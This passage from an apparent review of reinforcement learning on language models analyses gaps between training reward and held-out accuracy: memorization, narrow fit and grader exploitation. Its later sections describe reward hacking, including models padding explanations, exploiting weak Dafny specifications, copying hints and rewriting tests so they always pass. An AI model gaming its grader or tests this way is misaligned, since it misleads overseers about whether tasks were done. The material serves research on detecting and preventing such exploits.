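Wang, Yang and colleagues replaced the sail problem's stored answer with 4, a wrong answer that the untrained model sometimes gave. The policy learned it, and its best MATH-500 score was 57.0%, compared with 74.8% under the original key. When they instead used a long number that the model never guessed, training accuracy did not converge. MATH-500 reached 64.4%, higher than with the answer 4 and about the same as training on only the bonus for varied output. Both results fit the information argument, because the policy could memorize an answer that it sometimes gave but learned nothing from a key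 that it never matched.

A similar effect may explain why random errors in the answer keys did little damage in a larger set of 1,209 problems. The MATH-500 score fell only from 73.6% to 71.8% when 60% of the keys were wrong, and to 67.8% when 90% were wrong. If the policy seldom produced the random wrong answers, the faulty problems mostly had no effect on training.

Llama models seem to fit wrong answer keys more easily. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) corrupted the keys for 0% to 90% of the training problems. A Llama model's training reward rose almost equally fast at every level of corruption, but its accuracy on unseen maths problems was lower when half or more of the keys were wrong. This is strong evidence of memorization because the policy earned rewards for answers that no sound method would give.

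Rahman and colleagues also propose that a training reward that levels off quickly is a warning sign of memorization, while a slow climb indicates that the model is learning something general. They define saturation as the first step at which the reward reaches 99% of its maximum. When trained on eight maths problems, the Llama model saturated at step 55, by which point it had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated at step 302 and had gained 29.7 points by then.

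Fast saturation of the training reward is weak evidence of memorization by itself. The one-example runs on Qwen also saturated before step 100, yet they continued to improve on unseen problems. At step 55, the Llama model trained on eight problems did no worse on the main maths tests than one trained on 2,048, so repetition had not hurt its performance by then. The number of problems mattered later, and Rahman and colleagues found that Llama needed at least 512 for substantial generalization. They attribute the difference between Llama and Qwen to pretraining. When they gave a Llama model additional pretraining on maths, it behaved more like Qwen.

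### Twenty passes through the same problems

The 20-epoch run by Chen and colleagues is closer to ordinary practice. Training success kept rising after the fifth epoch while held-out accuracy stayed flat. The training problems came from the MATH collection and the test was MATH-500, so both sets contain the same kind of problem and narrow fit is unlikely to explain the gap. The late gain of about eight points in training success was largely specific to the training problems, which makes it memorization in the sense used here, unless the policy was exploiting errors in particular answer keys.

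The gain does not establish that the policy had stored answers, because it could also reflect greater reliability on problems the policy could already solve, which is how Chen and colleagues interpret it. Over the whole run, the share of training problems that the policy solved in at least seven of eight rollouts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. Greater reliability also requires little information. Singling out an answer that the policy already gives 75% of the time takes only 0.4 bits, compared with ten for an unknown three-digit number.

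Training could make a policy more consistent without changing its held-out accuracy. Suppose a policy solves half of all problems 70% of the time. On each of the others, it gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. After training, it gives its usual answer to unseen problems 90% of the time. Success on these problems rises from 70% to 90% in the first half and falls from 30% to 10% in the second, so the average stays at 50%. On the training problems, average success rises because the reward favors right answers in both halves.

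Results on two outside benchmarks fit this account. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The policy had become more consistent, and some correct answers it used to find occasionally had become too rare to appear in 256 attempts. But a policy that had memorized answers to the training problems could show the same change. The averages don't show whether the training gain came from problems the policy used to solve six times in eight or from problems it had never solved.

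Repeated training on the same problems can also make a model more reliable on new ones. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch, then applied reinforcement learning to 100,000 problems for up to 32 epochs, using PPO, the older method that GRPO replaced. Accuracy on unseen problems peaked at around 8 to 16 epochs and then leveled off. Pass@16 fell substantially after four epochs, but the share of correct answers kept rising on test problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

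Adding more problems caused a collapse in these runs, but repeating problems did not. With 350,000 or 400,000 problems, accuracy dropped sharply because the models learned to write answers that exceeded their length limit. A late fall in held-out accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that a policy has seen its training problems too often.

### Repeating problems without training for longer

Over many epochs, the model sees each problem more often and also trains for longer overall, so either could cause the plateau. To separate the two, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models on subsets of a maths collection, repeating smaller subsets more often so that every run processed the same total number of problems, counting repeats. The subsets had the same mix of difficulty, and every run presented problems from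 easy to hard. They measured held-out accuracy on 500 separate problems from the same source.

Held-out accuracy was not significantly worse with up to 25 repetitions than with fresh problems, but there were clear signs of overfitting at 100 repetitions. This is better evidence about repetition than the 20-epoch run because the runs were the same length. It suggests that training for 20 epochs does not necessarily reduce performance on new problems by itself, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' flat validation curve.

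The design confounds repetition with lack of variety, since a run with 100 repetitions contains only a hundredth as many different problems as a run without repetition. Either could cause the harm. Held-out accuracy also measures only the harm to performance on other problems. A policy could memorize its training problems over 25 repetitions without getting worse at others, and the gap between training reward and held-out accuracy would still grow.

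The threshold between 25 and 100 is unlikely to hold for other runs. In the one-example experiment, the policy saw the same problem 128 times in every step and continued to improve on unseen problems. Once it solved the problem almost every time, most groups of rollouts had no effect on the policy. Recipes that select problems of medium difficulty avoid wasting rollouts in this way, but they also repeat more often the problems the policy learns most from. Baroian and Berger reused problems that the policy solved about half the time and limited how often each could be reused. Accuracy rose faster at first than in ordinary training, then leveled off at the same point.

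### Discarding most of the update

*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* looks for overfitting in the changes to the model's weights. The weights form matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Any change to a matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row. The experiment trained two models on Countdown, a game about combining three or four numbers to reach a target. Every ten steps, the experiment kept only the largest pattern in the accumulated change to each matrix and continued training from there. A matrix with a single pattern has rank 1, so the paper calls this periodic rank-1 substitution.

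With the substitution, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct both earned much lower training rewards, but their test accuracy was only slightly lower. The paper presents this as evidence for implicit reward overfitting, concluding that the discarded patterns had raised the reward without improving general ability.

The substitution could also produce the same curves by disrupting training. It repeatedly removes parts of the policy that training has just changed, and those parts do more than raise the reward. In a related experiment that kept only the largest pattern after training, a 7-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score fell from 78.2 to 74.6, and its safety score fell from 77.4 to 73.2. Such damage could reduce the training reward by causing formatting mistakes or more erratic answers. If the test used a lower temperature than training, the same damage would reduce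 test accuracy less.

The LoRA experiments also make the overfitting explanation less convincing. Thinking Machines found that LoRA adapters restricted to rank 1 from the start learned as well as full training on two maths datasets. A rank-1 restriction therefore doesn't necessarily lower the reward, and the interruptions every ten steps may have lowered it instead. The comparison is indirect because the tasks differ and a continuously trained adapter can adjust to its restriction.

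Overfitting to particular problems also requires training on them more than once. If the Countdown run mostly used new problems, its training reward already measured performance on unseen problems, and memorization can't explain the difference. A better test would score the final policy from each run on both training problems and fresh ones, with the same sampling settings. If overfitting is the cause, ordinary training should have a clear advantage on the training problems and almost none on the fresh ones. A disturbed run should instead do worse on both.

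### What memorization predicts

If memorization causes the gap, the gap should depend on how many times the policy has trained on each problem. It should appear only from the second epoch on and grow as problems are repeated. Training for the same number of steps on new problems should prevent it. The most direct test would randomly assign problems in a single run to be used 1, 5 or 25 times and compare success across the groups. All the problems would share one policy and one training set, which avoids the confounds of both the 20-epoch run and the reuse experiment. Some researchers also look for traces of training on a problem inside the model, as *LaRA* (2026) does in the model's internal representations.

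The number of visits to a problem is only a rough guide to memorization, because the policy learns more from some visits than from others. A problem with 20 groups of mixed right and wrong answers gives the policy more opportunity to memorize than one it has failed 100 times. The gap should grow most on problems the policy solved occasionally at the start, and hardly at all on those it never solved.

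If the policy has memorized correct answers to the training problems, the gap should also remain after re-grading. A stronger grader will still accept those answers, so R(T, s) − R(H, s) will stay large. The exception is memorized errors in the answer key, such as the answer 4 to the sail problem, which a stronger grader would reject.

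## Fitting a narrow range of problems

A policy with a narrow fit has learned something reusable, such as a method for one kind of puzzle, but what it learned works only on problems like those in training. Memorization helps only with the specific problems memorized.

### The choice of held-out problems

Whether a gap appears can depend entirely on the choice of held-out set. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) trained a model only on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies and the solver must work out who is who from their statements. The model then solved 99.14% of test puzzles of the same kind, so a held-out set of these puzzles would show a gap of at most about one point. The gap would probably exceed 60 points on Zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to match people with houses and other attributes from a list of clues. The same model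 reached only 36.20% on those even after training on a different puzzle collection that raised its Zebra score.

How well training transfers to new problems depends partly on how they differ from the training problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested models that write programs to simulate bouncing objects. After training, the models fully solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined familiar elements in new ways, such as a box that both rotates and moves, compared with almost none before. They still solved almost no problems involving qualitatively new motion, such as perfectly periodic paths. *OMEGA* (2025) reports weaker transfer in maths. Training on 1,000 problems of limited complexity produced large gains within that range, but usually smaller and more variable gains outside it.

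Ordinary maths and coding datasets rarely allow such clean comparisons. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) therefore uses synthetic tasks, whose designers control exactly how the test problems differ from the training problems.

### Transfer to other domains

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, measured transfer between whole domains. They compared 18 published models trained with reinforcement learning against their earlier versions on 16 benchmarks covering maths, code and knowledge-based subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

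Individual results vary widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own domains, and without the two largest gains, the average change in those domains is −0.2 points. Both gains came from models trained on code. The earlier versions of these two models had solved only 0.5% and 5% of MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises, so they may often have failed to answer in the expected format. Part of the gains could therefore come from a change in format, as in Lyu's multiple-choice results.

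The 18 models also differ in their data and training methods, so Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on 40,000 problems in maths, code or knowledge-based subjects, with identical settings and one pass through the data. The model trained on maths gained 3.13 points on maths benchmarks and lost 1.81 on the other benchmarks. None of the three models significantly improved in accuracy across the other two domains combined.

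Training made only one pass through the problems, so repetition can't explain this, and the training reward already measured progress on new problems from the training source. In a longer maths run with regular checkpoints, most of the difference between the gain in maths and the change elsewhere also appeared during the first pass. The difference grew from 2.06 points at step 100 to 5.45 at step 600, around the end of that pass, and was 6.19 near the end of the second.

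A general grader exploit could also raise the reward on fresh problems. Hu and colleagues checked the rewards for 100 training examples by hand and found 94% correct in maths, 99% in code and 97% in knowledge. An exploit common enough to account for the results should have produced many more wrong rewards, so exploits are an unlikely cause. The check is least conclusive for maths, where training reward rose by only 9.7%, not much more than the 6% error rate. If the sample came from early in training, it would also miss any exploit that the policy learned later.

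The knowledge run is the clearest case of narrow fit. Its training reward rose by 71%, while its accuracy on the knowledge benchmarks fell significantly. Neither repetition nor grader errors explain this gap well. The training questions covered many subjects, but they evidently did not prepare the policy for these medical, legal and financial tests.

A domain label is a poor guide to how similar two sets of problems are. Training on code raised accuracy on BigCodeBench from 11.2% to 25.3% but lowered it on HumanEval from 65.2% to 53.0%, though both benchmarks contain programming problems. Hu and colleagues also tried a more precise measure of similarity. They had a strong model solve sample problems from every benchmark, labeled each step of its reasoning by type, such as planning, calculating or checking, and compared the mix of steps. Maths and code were the most alike, with a divergence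 of 0.18, while code and knowledge were the furthest apart, at 0.69, which fits the poor transfer from code to knowledge. However, the measure is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why training on knowledge improved maths when training on maths did not improve knowledge.

### Training on the test problems

Most held-out sets come from the same source as the training problems. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how informative such a set is. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another on its test problems, then scored both on the test problems, so differences in difficulty can't affect the comparison.

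On MATH, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.80% before reinforcement learning. The copy trained on the training problems reached 74.04%, and the copy trained on the test problems reached 74.00%. Across four benchmarks and two model sizes, the scores of the two trained copies always differed by less than one point. The gap was much larger with supervised learning on question-answer pairs, where the copy trained on the training problems scored 23.60% and the one trained on the test problems scored 64.20%.

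Reinforcement learning therefore caused almost no measurable memorization in these runs. But the runs lasted only five epochs, and the experimenters kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, which could come from before any memorization. In the 20-epoch run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, training success exceeded held-out success only after the fifth epoch. The difference would also be small if the base model's pretraining data included both sets of problems.

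Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that testing on unseen problems is no longer a sufficient test of generalization. This is correct for generalization beyond the training source, but the near-zero difference between seen and unseen problems does not mean that the policy has learned only shallow patterns. A policy would do equally well on both whether it had become better at maths in general or had learned only the patterns of this benchmark. Distinguishing these cases requires test problems that differ more from the training problems.

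The same team ran such a test. They used a language model to place 44,785 problems in a space where similar texts are close together. They trained on 2,000 problems from the middle of one cluster and tested on five sets of 80 at increasing distances. The table shows how much training changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Distance from the training problems | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
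|---|---|---|
| Closest | +2.25 | +7.25 |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest | −3.75 | −2.50 |

If the distant sets were harder, that might explain smaller gains but not losses. But the losses are weak evidence, because 2.5 points is only two problems out of 80. The steady decline in both models is more convincing.

A policy can also fit a narrow range of difficulty. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained the smaller model on either the easiest or the hardest of five levels of maths problems. The two versions scored 97.5% and 95.0% on new problems from the easiest level. On the hardest level, the version trained on easy problems scored 32.5%, while the version trained on hard problems scored 47.5%. The larger model showed almost no such difference, at 50.0% and 52.5%.

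### A gap under a proof checker

A very strict grader may not rule out reward exploitation as the cause of a gap. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. Each task contains a description in words, a program with an empty body, and a formal specification that the result must satisfy. The checker accepts a program only if it can prove that the program meets the specification on every permitted input.

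An accepted program earned a reward of 1, and one that compiled but failed the proof earned 0.1. Everything else earned 0, including programs that changed the specification or switched off the checking. The model trained on 618 tasks and was validated on another 265.

| Point in the run | Epoch | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | – | 0.022 |
| Best validation reward | 11.3 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
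| End | 13.2 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

Tan interprets the late divergence as overfitting. The training and held-out tasks came from the same collection of programming problems, so fitting a narrow range of problems is an unlikely cause. The policy could still have memorized the training tasks, since it had made about 13 passes through them.

The proof checker rules out errors caused by a wrong answer key, a test suite that misses a case or a judge that can be persuaded. But a proof establishes only that the program meets its specification, and the specification may not describe the task. In one task about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result be at least zero, so a program that always returned 0 passed. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the policy's program called that function.

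Tan found these exploits on validation tasks, so weak specifications raised the validation reward too. Exploiting them would create a gap only if weak specifications were more common among the training tasks, or if the policy learned tricks that worked on particular training tasks. The exploits also make the final validation reward of 0.539 an unreliable measure of how often the policy wrote the intended program.

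Programs that compile but fail the proof earn a reward of 0.1, so the average reward gives only a range for the share of programs that pass. If that share is v, the average reward is v when none of the other programs compile and v + 0.1(1 − v) when all of them do. A validation reward of 0.581 therefore means that between 53.4% and 58.1% of programs passed, and 0.539 means between 48.8% and 53.9%. These ranges overlap slightly, so the fall in validation reward could in principle come entirely from fewer programs earning partial credit. Partial credit cannot explain all of the final gap between training and validation reward, because at least 72.4% of the training programs passed, compared with at most 53.9% of the validation programs.

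The training curve averages eight programs per task instead of taking the best, so it can be fairly compared with the validation curve, which uses one program per task. However, both curves are noisy. Each point on the training curve covers only 16 tasks. If average rewards vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of each point is 0.10, so much of the rise from 0.595 to 0.752 could depend on which tasks were in the batch. The validation reward has a standard error of about 0.03, and its peak is the highest of about 100 measurements, so its fall of 0.042 could be chance. Training reward was higher than validation reward on average, so there probably was a gap, but it is unclear whether the gap suddenly grew at the end.

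Tan then removed tasks with trivial or unfaithful specifications and trained again on a wider collection. Validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. Training reward fell at the same time, from 0.197 to 0.090, so no gap appeared. This does not show that weak specifications caused the earlier gap, because the new run lasted only seven epochs and the first run had almost no gap even after eleven.

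### New problems after a plateau

If a policy has stopped improving because of the problems it was trained on, training it on different ones should help. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its developers had trained it for more than 20,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems, until its performance leveled off.

RLVE replaces the fixed collection with 400 small programs called environments. Each generates unlimited problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or completing a Sudoku, and checks the answers. Once the policy solves at least 90% of the problems at the current hardest level, the environment adds a harder one.

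About 1,100 GPU hours of training on these problems raised the model's average score on six maths, coding and logic benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing to train on the original data for 3,600 GPU hours added only 0.49 points.

This shows that the plateau was not the limit of what a model of this size could learn, but not why the old data had stopped helping. The policy might have memorized the old problems, fitted too narrow a range of them, or solved so many of them every time that they no longer provided a learning signal. The new problems differ from the old ones in several ways at once, because they never run out, involve different tasks and adapt to the policy. A different team produced the comparison model, so the training settings may have differed too.

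Zeng and colleagues also compared RLVE with training on DeepMath-103K, a large maths collection, starting from another model and using identical settings for both. RLVE did about two points better, so a difference in settings is unlikely to explain all of the earlier result. However, two of the six benchmarks test code or logic, which puts a maths collection at a disadvantage.

They also trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Each larger set led to better results on the unseen environments. All the runs had an unlimited supply of new problems, so the improvement came from the greater variety of environments. The smallest set contained only multiplication, and a policy trained on it learns less that is useful elsewhere, even though it never runs out of new problems. A larger set is also more likely to include an environment that resembles a test environment,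 so part of the benefit may come from closer matches instead of more general reasoning.

Training on more varied problems does not always help. Hu and colleagues also trained a model on an equal mix of maths, code and knowledge problems, keeping the total at about 40,000. It scored 1.91 points higher than the original model in code, but 2.17 lower in knowledge and 3.62 lower in maths. Difficulty may also matter. In the RLVE experiments, training on the same 256 environments produced worse results with a fixed range of difficulty than with adaptive difficulty.

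### What narrow fit predicts

If the gap comes from fitting a narrow range of problems, its size should depend on where the held-out problems come from, and it can appear during the first epoch. Accuracy on fresh problems from the training source should keep pace with training reward, while gains over the starting model should shrink as the test problems become less similar to the training problems. Re-grading should not remove the gap, because the policy's answers to the training problems are correct. Training on more problems from the same source should not close the gap either, but training on problems that resemble the benchmark should.

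A benchmark with harder problems can produce a similar pattern. To rule this out, researchers could train one policy on source A and another on source B, then test both on fresh problems from each. If each policy outscores the other on its own source, difficulty can't be the reason, because both face the same problems. The single-domain runs by Hu and colleagues come close to this design, although their benchmarks did not come from the training sources. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the maths-trained policy scored 78.9% and the code-trained one 70.0%. On BigCodeBench, the maths-trained policy scored 10.9% and the code-trained one 25.3%. But the maths-trained policy did better on HumanEval, another code benchmark, at 68.9% against 53.0%, so training on code did not give a general advantage in code.

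## Exploiting the grader

A grader exploit depends on a mistake by the grader, whereas memorization and narrow fit can cause a gap between training reward and held-out accuracy even if the grader never makes one. Training can spread an exploit from a few answers to almost all of them.

### How an exploit spreads

The loose matching rule in the divisor example accepts any list of numbers that contains the right one. Suppose that before training the policy writes such a list in 2% of its answers to each problem. Training can then spread the exploit in four steps.

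1. Sampling finds it. With 16 problems and eight rollouts for each, a training step contains at least one list 92% of the time.
2. The grader accepts the list, which gives it a positive advantage unless the whole group passes. The advantage is +2.65 if the list is the only accepted answer of eight, and +1 if three other answers also pass.
3. The update makes lists more likely. All problems share the model's weights, so lists can also become more likely on problems where none appeared.
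4. The next step contains more lists, which have a larger influence on the next update.

The exploit raises reward most on problems that the policy can't otherwise solve, because a list is often the only answer it produces that the grader accepts. On problems it can solve, a list and a correct answer earn the same reward. Once lists are common, the reward therefore doesn't favor a return to correct answers.

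### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues give the exact condition under which this process raises the reward and lowers correctness. They assume that the grader accepts every correct answer, and they use these quantities:

- p is the probability that the grader accepts an answer, which equals the average reward.
- q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.
- p(1 − q) is therefore the probability of a correct answer.
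- ṗ and q̇ are the rates at which p and q change during training.

Correctness changes at the rate (1 − q)ṗ − pq̇. Here (1 − q)ṗ is the correctness gained as the grader accepts more answers, and pq̇ is the correctness lost as exploits make up more of the accepted answers. Correctness falls when the loss exceeds the gain:

pq̇ > (1 − q)ṗ

Their Proposition 3.1 applies to idealized training, which takes infinitely small steps in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. It states that training produces a later policy with higher reward and lower correctness than an earlier one if and only if this inequality holds at some moment. Part of the proof is that if correctness is falling, the policy must be changing, and every change in idealized training raises the average reward.

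Suppose a problem has one correct answer and one wrong answer that the grader accepts, and the grader rejects everything else. The policy has three adjustable scores, one for each of these two answers and one for the rest. The table applies the formulas of Moya and colleagues to two such policies. The last three columns are rates per unit of training time.

| Correct answer | Accepted wrong answer | p | q | (1 − q)ṗ | pq̇ | Change in correctness |
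|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.0234 | 0.0090 | +0.0144 |
| 10% | 60% | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.0111 | 0.0129 | −0.0018 |

In both rows, the wrong answer becomes more common relative to the correct one. In the first row, the policy still gives rejected answers 60% of the time, and as these become rarer, both accepted answers become more common. In the second row, fewer rejected answers remain, and the wrong answer replaces some correct answers as well as rejected ones. An exploit can therefore spread for some time while held-out accuracy is still improving.

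In this simple policy, training increases the share of whichever accepted answer is already more common, so it would reduce the exploit's share if the correct answer were more common. Real models are more complicated because different answers depend on the same weights. Moya and colleagues split the growth of the exploit's share into two parts. The first is never negative and grows with q, because exploits influence the update in proportion to their share of accepted answers. The second can be positive or negative, and is positive if changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor exploits over correct ones.

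Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Fine-tuning had already taught the model to copy the hint some of the time, so the experiment shows how an exploit spreads but not how a policy discovers one. When they checked a random quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to adjust the updates, 95.2% of the answers were correct.

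### Random and systematic errors

Some grader errors can't start this process. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grader errors. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy produces that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

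Random errors weaken the learning signal without creating a trick to learn. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that the grader accepts a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects a right one. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If the grader rejects 15% of right answers and accepts 15% of wrong ones, J is 0.7. Right answers still earn more than wrong ones on average, but the difference is only 70% as large as with a perfect grader. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the part that all answers share, so learning continues in the same direction with a weaker signal. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which rescales the signal again. If J is zero, the rewards carry no information about correctness, and if J is negative, training favors wrong answers.

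Random grading errors give every wrong answer the same chance of passing, but a systematic error may let one kind of wrong answer pass every time. If a grader's only error is accepting lists, its false-positive rate is low when the policy seldom writes lists and very high after the policy has learned to write them. Testing the grader on the untrained model's answers can therefore greatly overestimate its accuracy later in training.

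### Errors shared across problems

How far an exploit spreads also depends on how many problems it works on. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this with a model of about 100,000 parameters that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. The model was small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the grader accepted the right answer and one specific wrong answer. In some runs every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, and in others several problems or all 64 shared one. The number of grader errors was the same in every run.

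A wrong answer that the grader accepts on one problem may be rejected on another, and the model's shared weights combine the effects. Let V be the share of all answers that the grader accepts, and let u be the share of problems on which it accepts a particular wrong answer. Before the division by the standard deviation, that answer has an advantage of 1 − V where the grader accepts it and −V where the grader rejects it. If the policy gives the answer equally often on every problem, and each update affects all problems equally, the average effect is

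u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

Training amplifies the wrong answer if u is larger than V and suppresses it if u is smaller. Suppose the grader accepts half of all answers, so V is 0.5. A wrong answer that passes on three quarters of the problems (u = 0.75) has an average effect of +0.25, while one that passes on a quarter (u = 0.25) has an average effect of −0.25. If V later rises to 0.8, the first answer's effect falls to −0.05, so training can amplify an error at first and suppress it later.

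A real policy gives a particular wrong answer more often on some problems than on others. Li and colleagues therefore replace u with a weighted share, which counts a problem more if the policy often gives that answer there and if updates on that problem carry over strongly. They caution that the formula describes only one of several effects and doesn't predict exactly where suppression turns into amplification.

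Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted answers. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0%, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, so that increase could be chance. The share rose clearly under other settings. At a higher learning rate, it rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. With GRPO it rose by 66 points, and with plain gradient descent, eventually every accepted answer was wrong.

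Li and colleagues then gave each problem a separate copy of the model, so that an update on one problem could not affect another. The share of wrong answers no longer depended on how many problems accepted the same one. This is strong evidence that the shared weights caused the difference.

They also compared two ways of repairing a grader that had both kinds of error. One repair removed a wrong answer accepted on every problem, and the other removed an equal number of errors, each specific to one problem. Removing the shared error gave accuracy 8 points higher than the other repair at one learning rate and 38 points higher at another. The number of errors a grader makes is therefore a poor guide to how much they will reduce accuracy. The training reward did not reveal this difference, since it was at least 0.973 after either repair. The main limitation is that the model was tiny and had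 learned the wrong answers from examples before reinforcement learning began.

### Training against an exact grader

It is usually hard to tell whether a rising reward reflects an exploit, because nobody can compute the true reward for every answer. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, designed a task in which a program can compute it. The model receives a decision to allow or block a computer action, such as an automated agent's use of a tool. The decision comes from a list of rules about ten features, including the user's role and any earlier violations. The model has to name the features that explain the decision.

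A set of features is sufficient if their values guarantee the decision, whatever the values of the other features. A sufficient set is minimal if no feature can be removed without making it insufficient. The exact grader finds every minimal sufficient set, rewards an explanation for covering one, and penalizes it for naming features that belong to none. A degraded version checks only how sufficient the named features are, so an explanation that names all ten features always satisfies it, even if few of them matter.

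The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each grader, then tested it on 96 decisions from rule lists it had not seen. Before reinforcement learning, the true reward was 0.731. Two runs with the exact grader raised it to 0.838 and 0.905. With the degraded grader, it fell to 0.667 in one run and 0.639 in another, although the first of these runs ended with a score of 0.940 from that grader.

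The policy had learned to pad its explanations with extra features. In the two runs with the degraded grader, the average number of named features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. With the exact grader, it fell below four. The padded explanations had no more words than before, so a length check would have missed the change. The 0.940 was measured on unseen rule lists, so the padding carried over to new problems.

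Several other degraded graders did not produce an exploit. One used an outdated rule list that lacked a rule, and training with it gave true rewards of 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as with the exact grader. Its scores were often wrong, but it tended to rank better explanations above worse ones. GRPO mostly depends on this ranking, because it compares each answer with others in the same group.

Random noise in the grader also lowered the true reward. The noisy grader had a 15% chance of misreading whether an explanation named each feature, which affected about 80% of explanations. The true reward fell to 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another, close to the results with the padding exploit, but the noisy grader's scores ended about 0.16 below the true reward. A fall in true reward is therefore not enough to identify an exploit.

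The degraded grader also did harm in all ten runs of a replication with different software, models and settings, and the harm exceeded two standard errors in seven. True reward was 0.017 to 0.096 lower than with exact-grader training, a smaller loss than the original experiment's average of 0.218. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, including the precision of the model's weights and the size of the trained add-on, but none accounted for it.

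### Leaky tests without a growing exploit

An imperfect grader does not always lead to a growing exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this in a preregistered experiment, with the main analysis fixed in advance. Zhang trained small models to write programs for 250 tasks from MBPP, which has about three tests per task that often miss errors. In the leaky runs, programs earned a reward by passing these tests. In the hardened runs, they had to pass a different set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Both used the same tasks, settings and five random seeds.

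The leaky runs earned 8.37 points more training reward. Zhang then used the generated tests to grade models from both kinds of run on 292 unseen tasks. After 400 steps, the hardened runs were ahead by only 0.20 points, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75, below the preregistered threshold of 1.5 points for a meaningful loss. Two other model families also stayed below this threshold. If anything, the comparison favored the hardened runs, because they had trained on the same kind of tests used for the final grading.

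Training did not make the policy exploit the leaky tests more often. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the generated ones made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Extending training to 800 steps did not increase this share either. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. Zhang took new samples from them on eleven tasks with persistent errors. On nine of these, the typical wrong output was at least as common among wrongly accepted programs before training as after.

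The leaky tests caused grader error from the first step, and the error stayed about the same size. This can explain why training reward was too high, but not why a gap would grow. The experiment can't rule out small effects on accuracy, or a larger effect in bigger models or longer runs. In an exploratory analysis of 47 held-out tasks with leaky tests, the leaky runs scored 1.6 points lower, but that result depended heavily on a few tasks and did not clearly repeat in the other model families.

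The generated tests were imperfect. When Zhang examined all 2,821 wrongly accepted programs from the main model, only 47.57% were clearly wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty generated tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The experiment therefore compares two imperfect graders and provides less evidence about the effect of moving to a perfect one.

### Exploits learned before reinforcement learning

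A policy may learn an exploit from examples before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown number game into a programming task. The model receives one file with the numbers and target, and another with a program that tests the solution. It can earn the reward by writing a correct expression, by changing the target, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. A separate check against the original problem gives the true reward, which is not used in training.

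The researchers first trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to exploit the grader. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. They kept only solutions that passed the test, a common way to filter training data, but about 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) had passed by cheating.

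After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, however, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began to exploit the test within 100 steps, and by the final evaluation they exploited it in more than 96% of their answers. The fine-tuning examples seem to have made the exploit just common enough to turn up during training. A step with 128 rollouts has about a 1% chance of containing an exploit that appears once in 10,000 answers, but about a 72% chance if the exploit appears once in 100.

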